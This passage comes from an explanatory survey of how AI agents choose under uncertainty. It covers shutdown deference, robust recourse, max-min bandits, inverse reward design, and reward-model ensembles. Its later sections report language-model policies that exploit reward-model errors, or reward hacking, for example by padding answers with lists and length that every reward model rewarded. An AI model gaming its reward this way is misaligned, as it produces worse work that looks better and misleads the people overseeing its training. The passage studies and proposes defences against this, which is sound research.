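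Training can also teach an agent to defer, even if it has no fixed priority and isn't uncertain about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this setup. Whether such an agent defers in a new situation depends on what its training rewarded.

Fixed priority has a large advantage over deference that comes from uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent averages or uses max-min, on its weights, or on how often it thinks people are wrong. It would have stopped Carey's faulty robot if the robot couldn't avoid receiving the shutdown order. But it does nothing until somebody gives that order. Even if both assistants obeyed every shutdown order, the max-min assistant could still never ask the employee whether she would like the full move, and the averaging assistant could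 fill her evenings before anyone thought to stop it.

Benavoli and colleagues show how a system can combine shutdown in the first layer with ordinary deference in the second. They assume that people may make mistakes about the task but not about whether they want the system to stop. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer watching a machine, but less safe for an employee who finds it hard to say no, because pressing the shutdown button is also a way of refusing.

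## Simulations of agents that choose across several models

Nobody can score a real calendar assistant's choice with certainty, because nobody knows which model of the employee is true. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true model, shows the agent only part of it, and counts how often each rule's choice works. Most of these tests concern causal effects or unknown payoffs, not what people want. They are still relevant because the simulated agent, like the assistant, has several models that fit the data but disagree about what its actions would do. The assistant's task is harder, because the simulated agents know what counts as success, such as an approved loan, or can observe their rewards.

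### Advice for people whom a classifier has refused

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) studies algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an automated refusal. In its example, a classifier turns down a mortgage applicant. The data show that savings and debt are related, but not which affects the other. If saving reduces debt, the easiest plan is to save more and let the debt fall, but if debt prevents saving, it is to pay off the debt and let the savings grow. Either plan fails if the effect runs the other way, because the second improvement doesn't follow. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but leads to approval in either case.

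The two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical independence. Observational data alone usually can't separate the members of such a class. Li and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing advice in this position:

- **Worst-case recourse** looks for the cheapest action that leads to approval under every graph.
- **Graph-weighted recourse** looks for the cheapest action that leads to approval under graphs with a required share of the total weight, such as 80%.

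The first applies max-min to success and failure. The second ignores how badly an action fails, so it differs from model averaging. If success means leaving the employee better off than her present calendar does, the full move is acceptable at any requirement up to 70%, whether its value under Pressure is −6 or −600.

The algorithms estimate the unknown equations behind each graph from 128 observations using Gaussian processes, which give a range of plausible curves. An action passes on a graph if its average predicted score, minus two standard deviations, is at least the approval threshold of 0.5. The worst-case algorithm searches with an exponential formula like the smooth rule's, at a setting close to max-min, but accepts only actions that pass on every graph.

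Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 refused people in each setting. For comparison, they also picked one graph at random for each person and treated it as correct. The table shows how many recommendations worked under the true model, out of the number made.

| Setting | One random graph | Every graph | Share of graph weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 6 graphs | 557 of 945 | 896 of 906 | 882 of 925 |
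| Chain of 10 variables, 10 graphs | 367 of 683 | 507 of 548 | 349 of 688 |
| Chain of 20 variables, 20 graphs | 181 of 433 | 251 of 341 | 184 of 436 |
| Loan, 8 graphs, savings not directly changeable | 121 of 143 | 17 of 19 | 186 of 202 |

The required share was 80% in the first three rows and 50% for the loan. In the 20-variable chain, relaxing the requirement raised the number of recommendations from 341 to 436 but cut the successes from 251 to 184, which is hardly better than guessing a graph. Among people who received advice from both algorithms, the relaxed advice had a lower average cost (1.72 instead of 2.23), but this is of little use because the relaxed advice usually failed.

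The relaxed algorithm's own check did not reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues tested its 436 recommendations on fresh samples from the fitted models, all of them still met the 80% requirement.

An 80% requirement would lead to success 80% of the time if the equations were accurate and the true graph varied from case to case in line with the weights. But in these chains the true graph always starts at the first variable, although the algorithm gives every starting point equal weight, so the success rate can differ from 80%. The results also varied widely between the ten simulated worlds behind each row. For the 20-variable chain, the average success rate across worlds was 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the advice must have worked for nearly everybody in some worlds and nearly nobody in others.

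The loan test gives the opposite result. It uses invented applicants with features such as education, income and savings. The relaxed algorithm helped 186 of them, while the worst-case algorithm helped 17. Four of the eight graphs reverse the arrow between income and savings and are outside the true graph's equivalence class, but the worst-case algorithm still had to satisfy them. When Li and colleagues raised the required share from 50% to 60%, so that five graphs had to agree instead of four, the relaxed algorithm's recommendations fell from 202 to 31, probably because raising income increases savings in only half of the graphs. A max-min agent can therefore lose most of its usefulness by having to satisfy models that better use of the data might have ruled out.

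### Averaging scores and choosing weights

Li and colleagues also compared worst-case advice with a form of averaging. For this test they gave the algorithms the exact equations for each graph, so only the graph was uncertain. The averaging rule accepted any action whose average classifier score across the graphs was at least 0.5. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked.

| Variables | Every graph | 80% of graph weight | Average score |
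|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 84.4% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 45.5% | 32.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 32.2% | 32.5% |

Averaging made more recommendations. With three variables, it made one for 99.3% of people, compared with 91.7% for the worst-case rule. The set-up guaranteed the worst-case rule's perfect record, because the true graph was always in the set and the equations were exact.

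This is a poor result for averaging, but not a fair test of expected utility, because the rule averages the classifier's scores rather than the applicant's utilities. With two equally likely graphs, scores of 0.75 and 0.3 average 0.525, so the action passes, although it leads to refusal under the second graph. An applicant who cares only about approval would count it as an even chance. The rule also picks the easiest action that passes, which favours actions that barely qualify. As before, the true graph was always the same, whatever its weight.

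Li and colleagues also varied the weights on the graphs, using 500 people in 20-variable chains and keeping the required share at 80%. With equal weights, 162 of 205 recommendations worked. With 0.8 of the weight on the true graph, all 236 did. They then put 0.8 on a wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated the benefits of easy actions. The algorithm made 258 recommendations, more than in either other case, but only 38 worked. Raising the required share to 90% improved this to 115 of 212, because a recommendation could no longer qualify by working on the wrong graph alone. Someone who can tamper with an agent's weights could cause the same failure, and the agent would appear to be helping more people.

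### Why a common action may not exist

Sometimes no action works under every graph. Suppose an applicant can change only one feature, and the classifier uses only another. Changing the first feature may help if it causes the second, but if the second causes the first, the change won't affect the decision. Li and colleagues prove that when the data allow both directions, no action can satisfy every graph.

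One example is star-shaped, with a central variable connected to 19 others. The person can change only the central variable. There are 20 equally weighted possible graphs, each with a different variable as the starting point. If the central variable is the starting point, raising it by 1 raises each of the others by 0.6. If one of the others is the starting point, that variable does not change when the central one is raised.

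The classifier adds up the outer variables after multiplying each by a weight, and these weights sum to 1. Raising the centre by 1 therefore improves the total by

0.6 × (1 − weight of the variable that stays put).

One outer variable has a weight of 1. Under the graph that starts at that variable, the improvement is 0.6 × 0 = 0, so nothing the person does makes a difference.

Li and colleagues added the graphs one at a time, in an order chosen to make the problem steadily harder, and counted how many of 100 people the worst-case algorithm could help. It helped all 100 when there were up to 15 graphs. The number fell to 95 with 16 graphs, 66 with 17, 38 with 18, 9 with 19 and zero with all 20. Exact calculations confirmed that the algorithm had not missed any solutions.

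With all 20 graphs, the graph-weighted algorithm helped 100, 95 or 38 people when it required 60%, 80% or 90% of the weight, respectively. All of that advice worked under the true graph, which starts at the centre. Relaxing the requirement therefore lost no successes here, whereas it lost dozens in the chains. The effect depends on whether the true graph is among those on which the algorithm allows an action to fail, and an agent that knew this would not need the other graphs.

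A max-min calendar assistant can at least leave the calendar alone, as it did when someone planted a model in which any change was worth −100.

### Averaging over the direction of an arrow

In the Li chains, the true graph stays the same whatever weights the agent uses. Kaptein's simulation draws the true graph at random, with an even chance that X causes Y or Y causes X, which is a much more favourable setting for averaging. Kaptein compares averaging with model selection, which picks the more probable graph and treats it as certain. Kaptein does not test max-min.

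Kaptein argues that averaging is worthwhile when the agent is quite unsure which graph is right, the graphs recommend substantially different actions, and the loss is sensitive to the action. For the employee, selection means assuming Want. At a weight of 0.7, selection and averaging both lead to the full move, so averaging gains nothing. If the full move were worth −20 under Pressure, an assistant that averaged would offer the slots and gain 2.1 in expected utility over one that assumed Want.

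Kaptein also gives a formula for the minimum gain, but it can't hold in general. Suppose the loss rises in proportion to the distance from the best action. An agent that averages across the graphs, with a weight of 0.6 on one of them, will then take the best action under that graph. Selection leads to the same action, so the gain is zero, but the formula gives a positive number.

In the simulation, the agent chooses how strongly to intervene on X. If X causes Y, the best action is proportional to the effect. If Y causes X, intervening on X achieves nothing, so the best action is zero. With selection, the agent either acts at full strength or does nothing. With averaging, it multiplies the full action by the probability that X causes Y, so at a probability of 60% it takes 60% of the full action.

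Over 6,400 runs, the mean loss was 0.103 lower with averaging than with the other rule. The gain was 0.144 with one method of estimating the direction and 0.062 with the other. It shrank as the sample size grew from 10 to 500, because the estimated probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 and the two rules became more alike. Raising the penalty for intervening roughly halved the gain, since both rules then led to smaller actions. Larger effects clearly increased the gain with only one of the two methods, from 0.023 to 0.100.

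Some of the gain comes from how Kaptein scores the actions. The target action already allows for the cost of intervening, but the score counts that cost again, so an action slightly smaller than the target scores better than the target itself. Averaging can therefore beat selection even when selection picks the right model. Suppose X causes Y, and the agent estimates the effect correctly and gives this direction a probability of 80%. At the lower of the two costs, selection takes the target action and has a loss of 0.100 times the target squared, while averaging takes a smaller action and has a loss of 0.084 times the target squared.

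According to the theorems behind the simulation, averaging minimises expected loss if the agent's prior probabilities match the way the truth is generated. Kaptein accepts that selection can do better when the probabilities are badly calibrated. The simulated data also contained clues to the direction of the arrow, such as a curved relationship or noise that varied with the cause, and had no hidden common causes. The employee's record contains no comparable clue, so these methods could not give her assistant a weight for Want.

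Kaptein warns that averaging can fail when small actions are useless. If one graph calls for a large increase and the other for a large decrease, a compromise near zero may be the worst choice under both. This danger comes from averaging the actions, whereas an agent that averages the losses, as model averaging does, would see that the compromise fails under either graph. In Kaptein's simulation the two procedures choose the same action because the loss is a squared distance, but they may differ under other losses.

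### Slot machines with unknown payoffs

Aryal and colleagues test max-min in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. Their agent is infra-Bayesian, so it plans for the worst case and carries forward the value of possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

In the first test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an opponent, picks new probabilities before every turn, so past payoffs don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret, the reward it misses by not making the best choice, is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per turn. An agent whose prior makes it pull arm 1 could have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per turn.

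The agents with the higher worst-case regret had priors that put all their weight on one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen arm 2. An averaging agent with that prior would expect 0.6 from arm 2 and 0.5 from arm 1. The test therefore shows that max-min can avoid the harm done by a bad prior, but not that it does better than averaging with a sensible prior.

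A second test shows the drawback of this protection. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm is also a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The averaging agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

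| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | averaging, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | averaging, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | averaging, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Averaging matched max-min in the risky worlds and had far less regret in the mostly safe ones when the prior was accurate, but it was disastrous when the prior was badly wrong. Medians don't reflect rare catastrophes. If each catastrophe in the last row added 1,000 to the regret once, the average would rise by about 15, and averaging would still have less regret than the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6.

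None of these tests includes the smooth rule, but their results allow a rough calculation of how it would choose. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so a pull is worth −9.3 on average, against 0.7 in a safe world. The other arm is worth 0.3. Suppose an agent makes a single pull, knowing which arm usually gives the higher reward but not whether that arm is trapped. An averaging agent picks that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world below 4%. An agent using the smooth rule at θ = 10 picks it only if the chance is below about 2.4%. A max-min agent that keeps the risky world in its set never picks it, however unlikely the trap.

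### Rewards as clues to what a designer wanted

An early test of cautious planning concerned uncertainty about the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that engineers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The probability that an engineer writes a given reward is assumed to be proportional to

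exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β measures how good the engineer is at the job. If two possible true rewards lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward can't tell the robot which one the engineer meant.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot travels to a target. The engineer wants the robot to arrive quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the engineer forgets to include it in the reward, but lava covers 5% of the test maps. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. The inverse-reward-design robot treats the value of lava as uncertain, because any value would have produced the same behaviour in training. It samples possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample, which usually avoids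 the lava.

The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed in the test, and when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw measurements. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types. The literal robot could then mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference because the training behaviour it reasoned from now depended on the sorted types rather than directly on the raw measurements. It had to find a reward that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

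Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because averaging over possible rewards is the same as following their mean, which in their view throws away the uncertainty. Averaging does rank routes the same way as the mean reward, but it would still avoid lava if the possible rewards included large enough penalties for it. The main experiment compared the cautious robot only with the literal one, so it doesn't show how averaging would have done. It also measured only how often robots hit lava, which favours caution. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava.

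They also ran into the baseline problem from the case of the employee who might have been having medical treatment, and compared three baselines. Setting the robot's starting position to zero makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Setting typical behaviour in training to zero worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expected the right baseline to depend on the situation.

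Later work also has the robot avoid what it is unsure about. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies this idea to a robot that learns from human driving and then meets water, which did not appear in the demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) build on the same inference, and the 2023 paper again plans for low variation or a good worst case.

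Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply max-min to a much larger set. They have a stand-in reward, and assume only that its correlation with the true reward is r in the situations that some reference policy visits. They derive the worst case over every reward that fits this description. Apart from constants that don't affect the choice, it is

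r × S − √(1 − r²) × √(D − S²),

where S is the policy's average stand-in reward, scaled so that the reference policy scores zero, and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. At r = 0.9, the weights on the two terms are 0.9 and 0.44. At r = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.87, so the agent has much less reason to depart from familiar behaviour. In situations the reference policy never visits, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The result is conservatism with the reference policy as its baseline, which is only as safe as that policy.

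Across five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference but used a single reward. Max-min training should do well on that measure, so the method's higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations are more informative.

### Measuring what the data leave open

All these agents benefit when their models include the true one or something close to it. An agent that learns preferences can't check for this by comparing its models with a true reward, but it can at least calculate how much its remaining models disagree.

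Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a measure of this disagreement. They consider every reward function that fits the feedback, find the largest loss each choice could incur, and pick the choice whose largest loss is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. For planning, they measure loss against the best policy for each reward function, so their method is the regret rule, not max-min utility. In the employee's case, the optional slots have the smallest worst-case regret, so the uninformativeness of her record is 6 if the assistant must choose one of the three options. A designer could decide in advance that 6 is too high and gather other evidence before the assistant chooses. The measure depends on the designer's assumptions about how wants produce feedback, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm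 only covers judging how much better one policy is than another.

*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty that comes from a small sample from uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Its method finds the range of effects that remains possible under every data distribution compatible with the sample. If that range includes both positive and negative values, with high probability more observations of the same kind can't settle which action is best.

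The method needs a causal graph. For the employee, this graph could include liking and pressure as hidden causes of her acceptances. The full move is better than the slots by 6 under Want and worse by 7 under Pressure, so more records of the same kind would not settle which is better.

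## Experiments with groups of reward models in language-model training

Researchers have tried versions of all three rules on language models by training several reward models, known as a reward ensemble, and combining their scores. These experiments are the closest thing to a large-scale test of averaging, max-min and the rules between them. The test is imperfect because the reward models in an ensemble usually differ from each other much less than Want and Pressure do.

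### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the model to give higher scores to the responses that raters preferred. They use the scores to improve a second language model, the policy. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the policy to write high-scoring responses more often.

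PPO training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. This makes the system conservative, with the original policy as its baseline. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a standard result, that the best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

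original probability × exp(score/λ).

If the reward model scores a response 1 point too high, the error multiplies that response's odds relative to any correctly scored one by exp(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

Selecting responses by their reward-model scores favours those whose scores are too high. If a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winning response's advantage over a typical response is error. Errors of this kind would slow improvement but not reverse it. Quality starts to fall when the search reaches responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its errors can be much larger. The score then keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

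### Five reward models from the same data

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, carried out the first study of ensembles as a remedy. They used a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. All five had the same data and settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

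- the mean, which is model averaging with equal weights;
- the minimum, which is the max-min rule;
- the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores, which lowers a response's score when the members disagree about it.

In one version of the experiment they also reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much.

The best-of-n sampling experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three combinations beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, while the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. One member that badly overrates a response can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit, but it can't raise the minimum when another member scores the response correctly.

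Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced it, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (λ = 0.01) for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2, and the final policy was noticeably worse. With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some of the reward models overrated.

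These results favour the two cautious rules on exploitability. However, the large reward model was the truth by definition, and the labels were reversed at random. Random mistakes are the kind that an ensemble handles best, because they push different members in different directions.

### Ensembles trained on human judgements

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using data from human annotators. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each language model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same language model with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

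On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models built on different base language models each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. This is the same pattern as with Want and Pressure, except that here the disagreement comes from chance in training.

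Using an ensemble of reward models improved the results, especially when the ensemble was more varied. For the largest reward models and the mean score, the table shows how often the summary picked by each method beat one from the original policy, according to an even larger reward model.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five built on the same original model | 87.3% |
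| Five built on different original models | 90% |

Which reward models were in the group mattered more than whether their scores were combined by the mean or by a more cautious rule. The mean was usually the best or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, although cautious scores did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summaries.

Adding a constant to one member's scores for a prompt can also change which response the minimum favours, but not which the mean favours. Comparisons reveal only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant leaves that member's predictions unchanged. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The minimum favours B, by 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores makes the minimum favour A, by 2 to 1. The mean favours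 B in both cases. A change of baseline reversed the calendar assistant's max-min choice in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this problem by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair near zero.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning still over-optimised the rewards from their ensembles. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which gave them less to get wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change.

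### Errors that every member shares

No way of combining scores can remove an error that all the members make equally. If every member adds the same undeserved bonus b to a long answer, the mean and the minimum both rise by b. The variance doesn't change, so the variance-penalised score also rises by b, as does the score from the exponential smooth rule at every θ.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits averaging. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean score is as reliable as the mean of

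J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result about training. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the policy that its members' average opinion would produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

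Disagreement between evaluators can't reveal the part of the error they all share. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount h and every evaluator's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, so we can't work out h from the scores. For the same reason, we can't separate liking from pressure using the employee's record. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

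The outside measure must also be independent of the evaluators. Eisenstein and colleagues' usual judge had learned from the same preference data as their ensembles, and when they replaced it with a different language model, they found more over-optimisation. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker for mathematics and a separate AI judge.

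The harder the system searches, the more damage the remaining error can do. If errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the quality lost by choosing the top-scoring response grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from 10 responses to 10,000 only doubles it. A reward model that fails badly on unfamiliar text may have much heavier tails, in which case this bound would not apply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel of judges can expose their common blind spots, and recommends testing whether tricks that fool one judge also fool the others.

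### Newer ways of using disagreement

Some newer methods use disagreement between reward models to limit how far the policy moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that their scores for the same answer were quite different. Their method multiplies the penalty for leaving the original policy by the variance of the scores. A response with a score of 2 and a variance of 4 gets the same boost as one with a score of 0.5 and a variance of 1.

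For each combination of language model and reward source, the experiment compared 80 policies trained with this penalty to 80 trained with an ordinary one, measuring how often training produced a policy worse than the original.

| Language model | Source of rewards | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ensemble of ten | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
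| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The method reduced risk, and the average reward was statistically the same under both penalties. But the reduction may come partly from staying closer to the original policy, since the new penalty is stronger than the ordinary one wherever the variance is above 1. In most of the tests, the rewards also could not have a shared bias, because a language model gave a range of scores for each text, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint.

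Other recent proposals also lower rewards that look unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each reward before picking the best of n responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward for uncertainty in the reward model and for uncertainty in the preferences behind it.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a worst-case rule without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on the raters' comparisons. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate parts, train one policy on each part, and give each response the lowest probability that any policy gives it. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to one.

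For example, suppose two policies give responses A, B and C these probabilities. The example leaves out a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Lowest, rescaled | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average slightly favours the two responses that the policies disagree about, while the worst-case rule strongly favours the one that both find acceptable.

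In tests on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse. The worst-case version improved and then levelled off, provided it had enough policies. On a standard set of instructions, its answers beat those of the original model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. Two or three policies were enough, and adding more made the results worse for two of the models because each policy then had less data to learn from. These comparisons show that the whole method works well, but measuring how much of the gain comes from taking the minimum would require a comparison with an average of the same policies.

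Drawing a response from the combined policy takes longer when its members disagree, so Barla and colleagues suggest that future systems could answer "I do not know" when drawing one takes too long. This would be a simple form of deference. The other ensemble methods could do something similar by passing a disputed response to a person.

One experiment appears to show that caution early in training can worsen over-optimisation later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then optimised it further against the mean score of three reward models. Their measure of over-optimisation rose with the level of conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. But even if conservatism had no effect, three results would have a one in six chance of falling in increasing order. The paper attributes the effect to conservative training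 making responses less varied, yet the measured variety was almost identical at all three levels. The result is weak evidence that caution usually worsens over-optimisation, but it is a reason to test whether caution introduced at one stage of training lasts through the next.

### One formula behind the three scores

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty began as separate rules of thumb. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the exponential formula of the smooth rule. Hahami and colleagues write its parameter as β instead of θ, and score a response at

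−β ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the members' scores r. We can expand this as a series whose first terms are

mean − variance/(2β) + (average cubed deviation from the mean)/(6β²) − …

As with θ, a very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of the series gives the variance penalty, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

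Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −2. At β = 0.25, the exact formula is

−0.25 ln(0.8 exp(−4) + 0.2 exp(8)) ≈ −1.6.

The mean is 0.4 and the minimum is −2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 8 × 0.36 + 2 × 5.76 = 14.4. Dividing by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do, gives a variance of 1.6, so the variance-penalised score is 0.4 − 1.6/0.5 = −2.8, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. Dividing by ten, as Coste and colleagues do, gives a penalised score of about −2.5, which is also lower than all ten.

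| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.1 | −1.8 | −7.6 |

The variance penalty can therefore lead to a choice that every member scores lower than another option. If the calendar assistant used it with β = 0.25 and its weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the optional slots would score 3.1 − 1.89/0.5, or about −0.7. The assistant would change nothing, although the slots are better for the employee under both Want and Pressure. Averaging and the exact exponential formula never lead to such a choice, and here the minimum doesn't either.

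Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the later terms well. With five members, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%. They think the minimum does poorly in some experiments because it discards every score but the lowest.

The paper by Hahami and colleagues is a derivation without experiments, and it doesn't prove that caution is right. It also derives an optimistic formula, β ln(average of exp(r/β)), by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is a success. In the example above, this gives about 0.9, which is higher than the mean. Hahami and colleagues use the pessimistic version to prevent over-optimisation, not because the mathematics requires it.

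### Whether the members are rival causal models

In most ensembles, the reward models use the same formula to explain why raters choose as they do, and differ in random seed, original language model or sample of data. Ten such models trained on the employee's record of acceptances would probably all learn that she likes evening meetings, because they would all treat her acceptances as signs of liking. They would disagree a little about unusual requests, but none of them would represent Pressure, so each of the three rules would move all her meetings.

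An ensemble of rival causal models would need members with different assumptions about how people's preferences produce their feedback. Suppose raters choose a long answer over an equally accurate short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1. Two models could both fit these comparisons but explain them differently. One could attribute the difference to the value people place on the extra detail, while the other could give length no value and attribute the whole difference to hurried raters taking length as a sign of effort.

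The three rules could now give different results. If both models score the short answer 0, Detail scores the long answer 1 and Shortcut scores it 0. The long answer's mean score is 0.5, so a policy trained on the mean still has an incentive to write at length. Its minimum score is 0, the same as the short answer's, so a policy trained on the minimum has no such incentive. But if we shift each model's two scores so that they add up to zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, Detail gives the long answer 0.5 and the short one −0.5, while Shortcut gives both 0. The minimum is then 0 for the long answer and −0.5 for the short one, so the max-min rule favours length. Anyone who builds such an ensemble will therefore have to choose its zero point deliberately.

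There seems to be no published ensemble of this kind. The closest work models the causes of shared errors among AI judges. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors, such as a liking for long or formal answers, that affect all the judges' scores. Because it uses only the scores, Afrin and Shihab's result implies that it must rely on assumptions about how those factors behave. *VoirDire* (2026) makes controlled changes that should not affect quality, measures how the judges' scores respond, and reduces the influence of those responses on the combined score. Both methods use a single causal account to correct the panel. Like the causal reward models that try to discard accidental correlates, they do not keep several accounts and choose under uncertainty about which is right.

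The intervention in "VoirDire" also needs someone to decide which changes should not matter, and Detail and Shortcut disagree about whether changes in length should. Changing the raters' situation would help more. If developers gave some raters plenty of time and those raters no longer preferred long answers, that would be evidence for Shortcut.

### How language models themselves choose

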